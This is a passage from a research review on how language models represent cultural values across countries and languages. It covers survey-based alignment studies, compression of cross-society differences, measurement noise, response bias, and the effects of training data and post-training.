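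| Forecast | 0.261 / +0.073 | 0.209 / +0.019 | 0.238 / +0.075 | 0.255 / +0.034 |

Changing only the language moved answers by 0.105 to 0.137, or between a third and a half of a step on a four-option question. But it brought them almost no closer to the people who speak the language, and three of the four models ended up slightly further away. Forecasts did better, with gains of 0.019 to 0.075. Even so, GPT-5.4 and Gemini closed only about a fifth of their original distance this way, Qwen about a tenth and Claude about 6 percent. (Some of the rest is impossible to close, as in the Egyptian example.)

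The country prompts were also in the local language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of combining country and language. The earlier result from *LLMs and Cultural Values* suggests English forecasts might have done about as well.

### One answer per question

Wedgwood and colleagues report 21,008 answers, which is exactly four models times 101 questions, 13 pairs and four framings, so each model answered each question once per pair and framing. This matters most for the language-only result. If a model sometimes picks a different option when it gets the same question twice, that alone would produce some shift and no alignment, which is the pattern in the first row. Without a second run in plain English for comparison, nobody can say how much of the 0.105 to 0.137 shift comes from the language and how much from chance.

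The effect of language may be larger than the table suggests. In the three English-speaking countries, the language-only prompt is the same as the plain English one, so its shift should be zero. If the averages include those countries, the shift in the other languages was about 30 percent larger than the table shows, though the alignment would still be close to zero.

Each average covers about 1,300 questions, so random variation should mostly cancel out in the alignment scores. Results for a single topic or country are less certain, and the difference between Gemini's 0.075 and GPT-5.4's 0.073 is too small to be meaningful.

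Refusals also complicate the comparison between models. GPT-5.4 and Qwen gave a usable answer at least 96 percent of the time, Claude about 92 percent, and Gemini 79 to 86 percent. Gemini refused most often in Arabic when the prompt mentioned a country. The scores cover only the questions that a model answered, so if Gemini refused the most sensitive ones, its forecasts may look better or worse than they would on the full set.

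### Religion moves, trust doesn't

The gains were concentrated in a few subjects. Religion was the easiest subject for all four models to forecast. On questions about religion and science, GPT-5.4 and Qwen each gained 0.187, far above their overall averages. Answers improved most on whether people believe in God, how important God is to them, and whether they would choose freedom or security, and the environment or economic growth. Answers on gender roles also moved toward local opinion, especially Qwen's.

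The models' answers hardly improved on questions about democracy, including trust in institutions and the fairness of elections. Qwen's forecasts on these subjects were slightly worse than the answers it gave when simply asked in English. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than the survey found and did not predict the unusually high trust that people reported in China. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic than average about science and technology, but they are less optimistic than average.

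Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models pick up differences that are easy to see. Many texts mention that Jordan is more religious than Britain, while few people write about how much Jordanians trust their courts. Trust may also be harder to predict because it can change quickly with a new government or a scandal, and the survey answers date from 2017 to 2022.

Jordan had the largest gain from forecasting in three of the four models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also had large gains. Great Britain, Canada and the United States gained least. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 for Britain and 0.025 for the United States, and Qwen got worse for all three countries. This is consistent with the plain English answers already leaning toward those countries, which would leave less to correct.

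Kenya's questions were in English, like the American ones, but naming the country still brought the forecasts noticeably closer to Kenyan opinion.

### A forecast is a factual question

A forecast, like the question about what share of Egyptians put obedience first, has a checkable answer. The answer is a set of percentages rather than a single date or number, but a wrong forecast is still a mistake about a cultural fact.

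The framing of a question shouldn't change the answer when it concerns an ordinary fact. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that a 20-year-old American woman's right to drive is the same whether she is the user, the character the model is playing or somebody else. But framing made a large difference to answers about values. GPT-5.4 and Gemini came closer to local opinion when forecasting than when role-playing for all 13 pairs, Qwen for 11 and Claude for 7.

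For GPT-5.4, the gain was 0.073 when it forecast local opinion and 0.031 when it was told to answer as a local person. The model evidently had information about local opinion that it didn't fully use in role play. This bears on the 2023 experiment, in which naming the culture corrected answers about values less well than answers about facts. A lack of information can't fully explain such results, at least in GPT-5.4, because the model used more of what it had when the request was reworded. But it probably explains part of them, since the forecasts were still far from perfect.

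The difference between forecasts and role play may be an underestimate. Every prompt, including the forecasts, ended with an instruction to choose the option that "best matches your view" if the model wasn't sure. A model that took this literally would have given its own opinion when asked for a forecast.

Models made for a particular region didn't necessarily forecast better. In Arabic, Jais 2, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, had an average gain of −0.022, compared with 0.036 to 0.121 for the four large models. On Russia, YandexGPT-5 Lite gained 0.010 and GPT-5.4 gained 0.081. The Hindi model Airavata about matched Claude on India but was well behind GPT-5.4. These regional models are much smaller than the commercial ones, so the results are weak evidence of how well a large Arabic or Russian model could do.

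In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) looked at both the average and the spread of models' answers. They tested several model families, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4, on ten countries. When they told the models to answer as a typical person from a country, the answers usually moved closer to those of people there, but not far enough to match them. The models' answers also varied much less than real people's do.

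In one study, researchers described individual survey respondents to the models by their values, such as how religious or tolerant they were, and asked the models to predict those people's answers to other questions. Averaged over many respondents, these predictions were more accurate than predictions based on the country's name, especially for countries such as Ghana. This suggests that the models can infer what a religious, tradition-minded person is likely to think about other subjects, but estimate poorly how common such people are in Ghana. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because only the descriptions contained real survey data from Ghana.

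### Everyday norms in 90 societies

The clearest measurements of how well models know other people's judgements concern manners. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 situations from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each situation combines one of 15 behaviours, such as flirting, arguing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 settings, such as a party or a bus.

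The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people from each society would give to behaviours such as flirting on a bus. The task was only to predict those ratings, so the models' own opinions of the behaviours should not affect the estimates.

Within a single society, the estimates were good. They correlated with the real ratings at 0.83 to 0.87, largely, one assumes, because many judgements are much the same everywhere. The differences between societies were another matter. To measure these, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) across societies for each situation:

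compression ratio = spread of the model's estimates ÷ spread of the survey averages

Suppose three societies rate kissing in a park at −1, 0 and +1. A model that estimates −0.5, 0 and +0.5 ranks them correctly, but its ratio is 0.5 because the differences between its estimates are half as large as the real ones. A model that estimates +0.5, 0 and −0.5 also has a ratio of 0.5, even though it reverses the order. The researchers therefore also calculated the correlation between estimates and survey averages across societies.

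The average ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49 for the four models, so they made societies look less than half as different as the survey did. This is called *compression*. The average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33, so the models often misjudged which societies were stricter. Sampling error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54, and correcting for both sampling error and inconsistent model answers raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

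Within a society, the models' estimates for different situations were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out as the real ratings. The models overstated the difference between good and bad behaviour but understated the difference between societies such as Japan and Brazil, so a general tendency to avoid extreme numbers can't alone explain the understatement.

The models did much better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did best on behaviour that people tend to call vulgar. This may be because people write more about how attitudes to sex differ between countries than about how attitudes to everyday acts like reading a newspaper differ, which would fit the results on religion and trust. That writing may also produce caricatures, such as the 2023 model's account of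 Russian attitudes to unmarried sex.

The human ratings are limited because about 70 percent of the respondents were students and the samples weren't representative of their countries. But when GPT-5 was asked to predict the ratings of university students specifically, it did hardly any better (a correlation of 0.30 with the students' averages, against 0.28 for the general prompt).

### The same forecasts in local languages

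The main estimates were all in English. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test for 16 societies and 30 situations, in the language of each society's survey:

| Model | Compression ratio in English | In the local language | Correlation in English | In the local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
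| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

The local language helped every model a little. This resembles knowledge exams, where strong models recall some local facts better in the local language, and it fits the idea that a forecast is a factual task. The reduced compression can mislead, however. Claude's estimates became twice as spread out, but its correlation rose by only 0.04, so most of the added difference between societies wasn't accurate. A model may use a rating scale differently in Turkish and German, which would make Turkey and Germany look further apart without any knowledge of either.

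Algeria and Saudi Arabia provide a good test, because people in both answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the real differences between the two countries, in English or Arabic.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the situations with no society named. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States. In Claude Opus 4.6, they were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. When the researchers compared the default ratings with the survey, Americans ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness out of the 90 societies. The default ratings therefore resembled the models' ratings for the United States more than they resembled Americans' actual answers.

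That is fairly direct evidence of an English default for norms, but only for questions in English. The team didn't run the test in Korean or Hindi without naming a society, so it is unclear whether the models would still have assumed the United States.

### When language does make a difference

Several studies have found larger effects of language than Wedgwood and colleagues did. In the best known, *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and English. The measures assess whether people see themselves mainly as separate individuals or as members of a group, and whether they think analytically, by focusing on an object and its properties, or holistically, by attending to its context. Both models gave more group-minded and more holistic answers in Chinese than in English, which matches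 the differences that psychologists report between Chinese people and Americans.

This result is compatible with a strong lean toward American values, because Lu and colleagues compared the model's answers in English with its answers in Chinese. Suppose that Americans average 40 on a scale of group-mindedness, Chinese people average 70, and a model scores 35 in English and 45 in Chinese. The model is more group-minded in Chinese, as the psychologists would predict, but in both languages its score is closer to the American average than to the Chinese one.

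Such a change would still count as positive alignment on the measure that Wedgwood and colleagues used, so the two results differ for other reasons too. Lu and colleagues studied one pair of languages, while the near-zero scores are averages over seven, and in some of those the answers may have moved the wrong way. The questions also differed, and the language used may affect scores on a psychological measure of group-mindedness but not answers about trust in the courts.

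Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, dispute that these tendencies are stable. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which compares GPT-4o with ERNIE 4.5, gives another reason for caution. On text tasks about emotion, ERNIE, the Chinese model, gave higher scores to both excited and calm feelings, which contradicts the pattern in people. This looks more like a general tendency toward intense or wordy answers than like Chinese culture.

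Results also depend on the model. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that Llama 2 and Mixtral could express different values when asked the same question in Chinese and English. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compares how well newer models match the United States and China. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could reach an acceptable match with either country, depending on the language of the prompt and the culture it named. GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek V3.1 stayed close to the United States in both languages, even when the prompt named China. A result for one generation of models may therefore not hold for the next, even from the same company.

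Political questions about China are a special case because the language clearly affects the answer. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* had found evidence of Chinese state media in training data. But an answer closer to what the state publishes isn't necessarily closer to what Chinese people think, and a test that measures only the difference between languages can't distinguish the two.

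The effect also depends on the language tested. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They told the model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and to give their responses, rather than asking for its own opinion. Another model then counted how many of the imagined people were in favour. The prompt didn't say where the ten people lived, so the model had to assume a population, just as it must assume a country when somebody asks for the emergency number.

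The team tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. In Dutch, five of the six models produced imagined people who were closer to Americans than to the Dutch. In Danish, three models did, including the oldest OpenAI model and the smallest Gemma. In Portuguese, none did. A researcher using the same method and models could therefore conclude that there is a strong American bias or none, depending on the language.

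Models with a better command of a language didn't reliably come closer to local values. Gemma models that scored higher on language tests did so in all four languages, but higher-scoring OpenAI models did so only in English, and in Dutch the relationship was reversed. All the matches were weak, with correlations no higher than about 0.4, and they varied from one run to the next. Because the countries' own survey answers are mostly very similar (correlations of 0.7 to 0.95), the difference between a "Danish" and an "American" result may come from a handful of topics.

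The language of the prompt seems to have a less predictable effect once the prompt names the country. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) told ten models to play an average person from each of 20 countries, and asked the questions for each country in all 20 of the countries' languages. The questions came from a 24-question survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which gives each country six scores, including one for individualism. American companies' models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, matched the United States best in English and China best in Chinese. Chinese companies' models, such as Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek V2.5, showed the opposite pattern.

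Whichever country they were playing, the models' scores stayed close together near the middle of the scale, another case of compression. To avoid rewarding models for countries that are near the middle anyway, Sukiennik and colleagues used a ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries ÷ model's distance from the country

A model that ignored the named country and always gave the worldwide average would score exactly 1, because the two distances would be the same. The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany at 1.13. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh, so for most countries the models' role play was less accurate than the worldwide average would have been. Some of the error may come from the formula that turns answers into Hofstede's scores, which includes constants chosen to fit a range, but that wouldn't explain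 why the United States scored so much higher than the other countries.

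## Do survey answers show a model's values?

Studies of the same question often disagree because researchers ask it in different ways, which casts doubt on value surveys in general. A tester can mark each holiday in a list right or wrong, but cannot do the same for a "2" on a five-point scale. That score may reflect a real lean in the model, but it may also come from the order of the options, the tone of the prompt or chance.

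If so, part of the difference between facts and values comes from the survey method. Suppose a model's answers to one question vary at random around an average. Then, for a single answer:

expected squared distance from local opinion = (model's average − local average)² + variance of the model's answers

If the model's average is one step from local opinion and the variance is also 1, the expected squared distance is 2. A named-country prompt that corrected the average perfectly would remove only half of it, and values would seem to resist repair. (On a map that combines many questions, the random part shrinks.)

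Random variation in answers can make a model's position harder to measure, but it has no preferred direction, so it can't make model after model look more like Sweden than Jordan. A consistent habit, such as choosing high numbers or the last option, could do that, so researchers need to test for both habits.

### Rewording and reordering

Early doubts centred on the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions and no neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave it to ten models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. Unless the prompt required a choice, the four GPT models almost never picked an option.

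The team then put the propositions to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in ten wordings with the same meaning. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. For example, GPT-3.5's answer to the proposition that sex outside marriage is usually immoral changed from agreement to disagreement when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Changing the wording moved each model's position on the test by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's positions.

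Yet GPT-3.5 and Mistral both stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording. When they wrote opinion pieces instead of picking options, they reversed their majority answer on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. Most of the reversals on social questions (85 percent for GPT-3.5, 69 percent for Mistral) made the models look more libertarian, so the multiple-choice format had hidden some of their social liberalism rather than creating it. On economic questions, most of the reversals moved the models to the right.

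In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested five larger models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, reversed the order of the options, and switched between asking for a number and asking for the words of the answer. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the typical spread between the 15 countries in their data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

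The best-known example from Khan and colleagues concerns the value of human life. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on prompts that forced it to choose. Khan and colleagues found a similar ranking with a four-point scale that had no neutral option. With a five-point scale, GPT-4o chose "no preference" in every comparison and the ranking disappeared. This shows that a small change of format can decide whether a study finds a bias. It doesn't prove that the model treats all lives equally, because post-training may have taught it to give the neutral answer when one is available.

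Khan and colleagues also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from people's answers as countries' answers were from each other. With a software-optimised prompt, they were 1.9 times as far. If the human figures are national averages, part of that gap arises because a model has to pick a single option, while averages rarely reach the ends of a scale.

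### Telling chance from wording

Neither of these studies separated the effect of wording from that of chance. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, did so for the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which Tao and colleagues had used in 2023. They tested 12 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, only in English. To measure chance, they repeated each question ten times with the same prompt. To measure the effect of wording, they used 30 prompts, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions such as "an average human being". They then calculated a ratio for each model and question:

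noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeats + spread over wordings) ÷ spread between models

Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.3 when the same question is repeated and 0.9 when it is reworded, while the average answers of different models have a standard deviation of 1.0. Answers from this one model then vary almost as much with wording as the averages vary between models, so a single answer can't reliably distinguish this model from the others.

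The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the researchers could calculate it (42 percent). The table shows some of the models' average map positions under the neutral tone, with higher numbers meaning more self-expressive or more secular:

| Model | Self-expression | Secular values | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
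| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Yi 6B (China) | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (China) | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |

A change of tone moved Mistral by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, but moved the small Qwen by only 0.1. GPT-4o and Yi are 0.5 units apart, which is too close to call either one more Western with confidence. GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are 5.2 units apart, and tone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

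The "signal" in the 42 percent ratio is the difference between models, such as GPT-4o and Yi, not the difference in opinion between countries, such as Sweden and Egypt. If all 12 models had rated homosexuality as almost completely justifiable, the spread between them would have been tiny and the ratio could have been very high, even though their liberal lean would have been obvious.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers can vary between prompts even when their average is stable. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, the model gave a different number for 25 of 29 alternative prompts than for the reference prompt. The standard deviation was 1.2 on a ten-point scale, so most of these changes were probably small rather than reversals of opinion. The figures also understate Claude's randomness, because the team could not vary the model's random seed.

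Changing the survey's wording also affected the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because one model often refused to answer the original question. The median ratio was 1.45 with this wording and 0.95 when they went back to asking how important God is. This is a reason to be cautious about the 2023 experiment, whose statements also differed from those in the World Values Survey.

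Some models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the survey questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 prompts, and AceGPT, a model made for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Post-training tends to make models avoid sensitive topics, and these are often the topics on which countries differ most.

### One model, several distances

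Survey answers also depend on how a program picks words from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next word, while sampling, which chat products usually use, draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared the two methods on 143 World Values Survey questions in English, German and Czech. He tested four small open models and asked either for a number alone or for reasons followed by a number.

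His main measure is the average squared difference from a country's mean answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between Americans and Britons is 0.009, and between Germans and Iranians it is 0.069. Mistral 7B's distance from Americans depended heavily on the method:

| Prompt | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasons, then a number | 0.188 | 0.022 |

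The same model could therefore look about as close to Americans as people in another Western country are, or almost three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians. Some of the improvement from sampling occurs simply because averaging many varied answers pulls the result toward the middle of the scale, where most national averages are.

Libovický also checked whether the models' answers correlate with one another as people's do. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for instance, may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, both across survey respondents and across repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between any two countries was at most 0.95, while the distance between the four models and the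 United States ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. Mistral matched American averages best with sampled answers and reasons, but its distance in that setup was 1.62.

A model can therefore match a population's average while combining opinions in ways that people there rarely do. The test may exaggerate this because the model answered all the questions in each run in one conversation, so it could see its earlier answers and make later ones fit.

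### Habits that look like values

Psychologists have long known that some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire says. To detect this, personality tests include items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". If F is someone's average answer to the first kind, R their average answer to the second kind, and m the midpoint of the scale, then:

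trait = m + (F − R) ÷ 2

response bias = (F + R) ÷ 2 − m

Suppose a survey pairs a statement about worrying with its opposite, each answered on a five-point scale. A worrier might answer 4 to the first and 2 to the second, which gives a trait score of 4 and a bias of 0. A respondent who answers 4 to both gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a bias of 1.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied this method to 56 models and about 21,000 people. Response bias explained 81 to 90 percent of the variation between models on five personality traits, compared with 9 to 16 percent of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models showed less response bias than the open ones but more than people.

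These were personality questions, so the percentages may not apply to cultural values, but the same habit could still distort a value survey. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, GPT-4o and three other models always gave homosexuality 10 out of 10, as would a model that simply favoured high numbers. On the importance of God, a high number counts as religious, so the same habit would make a model look less secular. A survey that mixes both kinds of question is partly protected against this distortion.

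*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark for values, lacks that protection. In it, 20 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between two reasonable actions in 224 invented situations. The researchers kept the actions in a fixed order, and the liberal or secular action came second in 129 of the 141 situations where they could identify it automatically. A model that tended to pick the second option would therefore look liberal.

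Even so, the ranking of models was fairly stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second for both liberal and secular choices in every role, while GPT-5 was always in the bottom quarter for liberal ones. For the 11 models that also took the test in Russian, the Russian and English rankings were more similar than chance would predict. The scores themselves varied a lot between roles. On average, the models chose the liberal or secular action 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 percent when acting on a user's behalf. Each role had its own situations, which may explain some of the gap. If the gap is real, surveys overstate how liberal a model will be when it does a task, because they mostly ask for judgements.

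### Which findings survive

The broad lean toward liberal and self-expressive values is robust. Under the neutral tone, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map, including those from Chinese companies, fell in its self-expressive half. Their average was only 0.39 units from the earlier position of the GPT models. The two models tested on the political compass also stayed socially liberal under every rewording, and were more strongly so in free writing.

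But that lean, like the one Tao and colleagues found, is broader than a default to the values of English-speaking countries. In Nguyen and Ahmad's results, the small Qwen model is far more secular than any English-speaking country. The prompts were in English and told each model that it was a human being, so the study can't show what the models would say to someone who writes in Arabic.

Survey answers can't reliably establish a model's exact coordinates, at least without a margin of error, or small differences between languages. Khan and colleagues often moved answers about as far by reformatting English questions as Wedgwood and colleagues did by changing the language, though the two studies' scales aren't identical. Language probably does have some effect. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that a model was harder to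 recognise by its questionnaire answers across languages than within one.

Rewording questions changes scores on factual tests as well as on values surveys, but on a factual test the tester still knows which answers are right. If a model rates a survey statement 3 in one run and 4 in the next, neither rating is a mistake, and the tester has to repeat the question many times to find the model's usual rating.

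### The moral of a story

Few people ask a chatbot to rate abortion from 1 to 10, so several teams have looked for values in more ordinary tasks. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) used the task of stating a story's lesson. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries, and translated each summary into all 14 languages. People in those countries wrote 588 morals. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and five smaller models wrote morals for the same summaries, mostly with a prompt to answer as a native speaker from the reader's country.

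To compare two morals, the researchers turned each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. The two large models' morals were more similar to a typical person's than two people's were to each other. But the morals from five of the seven models varied less between languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral in 12 of the 14 languages. The other two models were small and wrote poor morals, so their variety probably wasn't a sign of cultural sensitivity.

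A simpler explanation for some of this apparent compression is that different people wrote the human morals in each language, whereas one model wrote its morals in all 14. A single person fluent in 14 languages would probably repeat themselves too. The human morals also varied mostly between individuals rather than between languages. Morals by two people writing in different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which could be due to chance.

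The study shows that the models' morals are alike, but not that they default to the values of English speakers. To show such a default, the researchers would have to check whether the Arabic morals were closer to those of English-speaking readers than to those of Egyptian readers. The values in the morals don't suggest an obvious American slant. Compared with people, GPT-4o and Gemini wrote more about security and kindness, which are popular almost everywhere, and less about power and pleasure.

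Readers in all 14 languages preferred GPT-4o's morals to those written by people, even people from their own country. Among the human-written morals, they slightly preferred those from their own country. A polished general lesson may therefore appeal to readers more than a local one, and training a model on such preferences would do little to make it vary its lessons by country.

### Debates in English and Chinese

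*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 281 statements from Kialo, a website where people argue about politics and ethics. GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 gave arguments for and against each statement, then agreed or disagreed with it. The same models had labelled what agreeing with each statement would imply on Hofstede's six dimensions, and people checked a sample of the labels.

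The American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, and the Chinese ones disagreed. The team took this to mean that the Chinese models are more accepting of hierarchy. In the main comparison, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

That comparison includes only statements on which the two groups disagreed, which exaggerates the difference between them. This selection alone wouldn't make the difference go in the right direction six times. But the American models answered in English and the Chinese models in Chinese, so the difference could reflect the language as well as the developer's country. On the full set of statements, Qwen still fitted the Chinese pattern, while DeepSeek was as opposed to hierarchy as the American models and the most indulgent of the four.

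Most of the differences between each model's English and Chinese answers were small enough to be due to chance. DeepSeek showed one of the larger differences. It was more opposed to hierarchy in Chinese (−0.43 on a scale from −2 to +2) than in English (−0.22), even though surveys find that people in China accept hierarchy more than Americans do.

GPT-4.1 mostly expresses the same values in Chinese as in English, so for a Chinese speaker the result resembles an English default. Qwen also keeps its values when used in English, but they are closer to Chinese values. The values expressed therefore depend more on the model than on the user's language, though the evidence comes from only two models per country. The statements are also a weak test of everyday values, because some concern the American Electoral College or Brexit, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

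### Questionnaires and real dilemmas

Even a perfectly reliable questionnaire might not predict what people want in a particular situation. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruiting over 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for a dataset called Re³Culture. Participants filled in a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as conformity and self-direction. They then chose realistic dilemmas that mattered in their culture, ranked the values at stake and wrote the answer they thought best.

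The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked in a dilemma and checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. The orders matched about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Some of the mismatch may come from the model that matched participants' own words to the ten values. But priorities also changed with the topic. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.20 against 0.15), while self-direction far outweighed conformity in questions about personal life choices (0.36 against 0.12).

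Models show a similar gap between their questionnaire answers and their responses to situations. *STONIC* (2026) compares models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to everyday scenarios. Didenko and colleagues report a median correlation of 0.04 between the two, though the questionnaire items and scenarios weren't matched.

Final answers don't reliably reveal values. In one example from Yao and colleagues, a participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted media companies held responsible for misinformation, but the Singaporean cared mainly about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public order. A test that recorded only whether they agreed with holding companies responsible would have shown no difference between them.

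When models played members of these communities, their questionnaire profiles varied less than real people's did. The profiles were usually closer to what participants thought their community valued than to what participants valued themselves, and closer to the answers of adults under 45 than to those of older adults. This suggests that the models had learned a society's public image better than its members' private opinions. The data include no American or British group, so they can't show whether the models' errors leaned toward the values of English-speaking societies.

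## Experiments on training and internal workings

Testing a finished model can show that naming a country corrects its facts better than its values, but not why. To find causes, researchers have to vary how they train a model or change something inside it. There are four main explanations, each with its own prediction:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| English text covers local facts well but local moral debate poorly | More text in the local language should help with values more than with facts |
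| Post-training gives the assistant one set of views | Values should change during post-training and then stay much the same in every language |
| Languages share internal representations that lean towards English | Facts and values should both lean towards English-speaking countries when the prompt names no country |
| Developers train models to carry knowledge between languages | This training should make both kinds of answer more alike across languages |

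Shared representations and transfer between languages would affect both facts and values. So they could explain why models default to English-centred answers, but not by themselves why values are harder to correct.

### What English text covers

Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a model to label 5.6 million items, mostly from public training datasets, by place and by type of cultural content. Of the English web documents with cultural content and an identifiable place, 18 percent were about the United States and 8 percent about India. The United States, Britain, Australia and Canada together made up about 30 percent, so most of this English text was about other countries. A model could learn many local facts from it without any text in the local language.

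In every dataset, the largest categories of cultural content were facts and mentions of things such as food and holidays, ahead of preferences and social behaviour. Sahu and colleagues suggest that this is partly why models do better on cultural trivia than on questions about preferences. The pattern fits the coverage explanation, but it is only a correlation. A proper test would compare English text about India with Hindi text about India and check whether moral debate is scarcer in the English text. The labels are also less reliable for type of content than for place. In English, the model's agreement with human annotators was 0.27 for type and 0.94 for whether there was a place, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

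The paper's title refers to a decline in cultural content from one stage of training to the next. The share of cultural content was 65 percent in the pretraining sample, 12 percent in an instruction dataset, 18 percent in a preference dataset and under 1 percent in a dataset of reasoning problems. These figures exaggerate the fall after pretraining. The team gave the labelling model whole web documents but only the prompts from post-training data, and longer texts are more likely to mention a place. The team also took up to 10,000 documents from each language other than English, which gives small languages far more weight than they have in real training. Still, mathematics alone makes up about two-fifths of the instruction dataset, so post-training probably does offer fewer chances to learn about local life.

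The coverage explanation doesn't neatly separate facts from values, either. Strong models recall folk customs and other local facts better in the local language, so English text evidently misses some facts too. Models also forecast religious belief better than trust in institutions, although both are matters of values. How much people write about a subject may matter more than whether it is a fact or a value. But ERNIE, which was trained on a much larger share of Chinese text, still gave World Values Survey answers closer to English speakers' opinions.

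### When a model's values form

Early evidence about post-training came from comparing released models with their base models. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested models built on Llama 2 and Mistral 7B with 245 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 points closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, while the chat version was 3.5 points closer to American opinion. The chat version was also 4.5 points closer to American than to Jordanian opinion, up from 0.3 in the base version, and 3.1 points closer to American than to Chinese opinion, up from 1.4. Its closeness to American opinion relative to German and Australian opinion did not change significantly, which suggests a move towards Western opinion in general.

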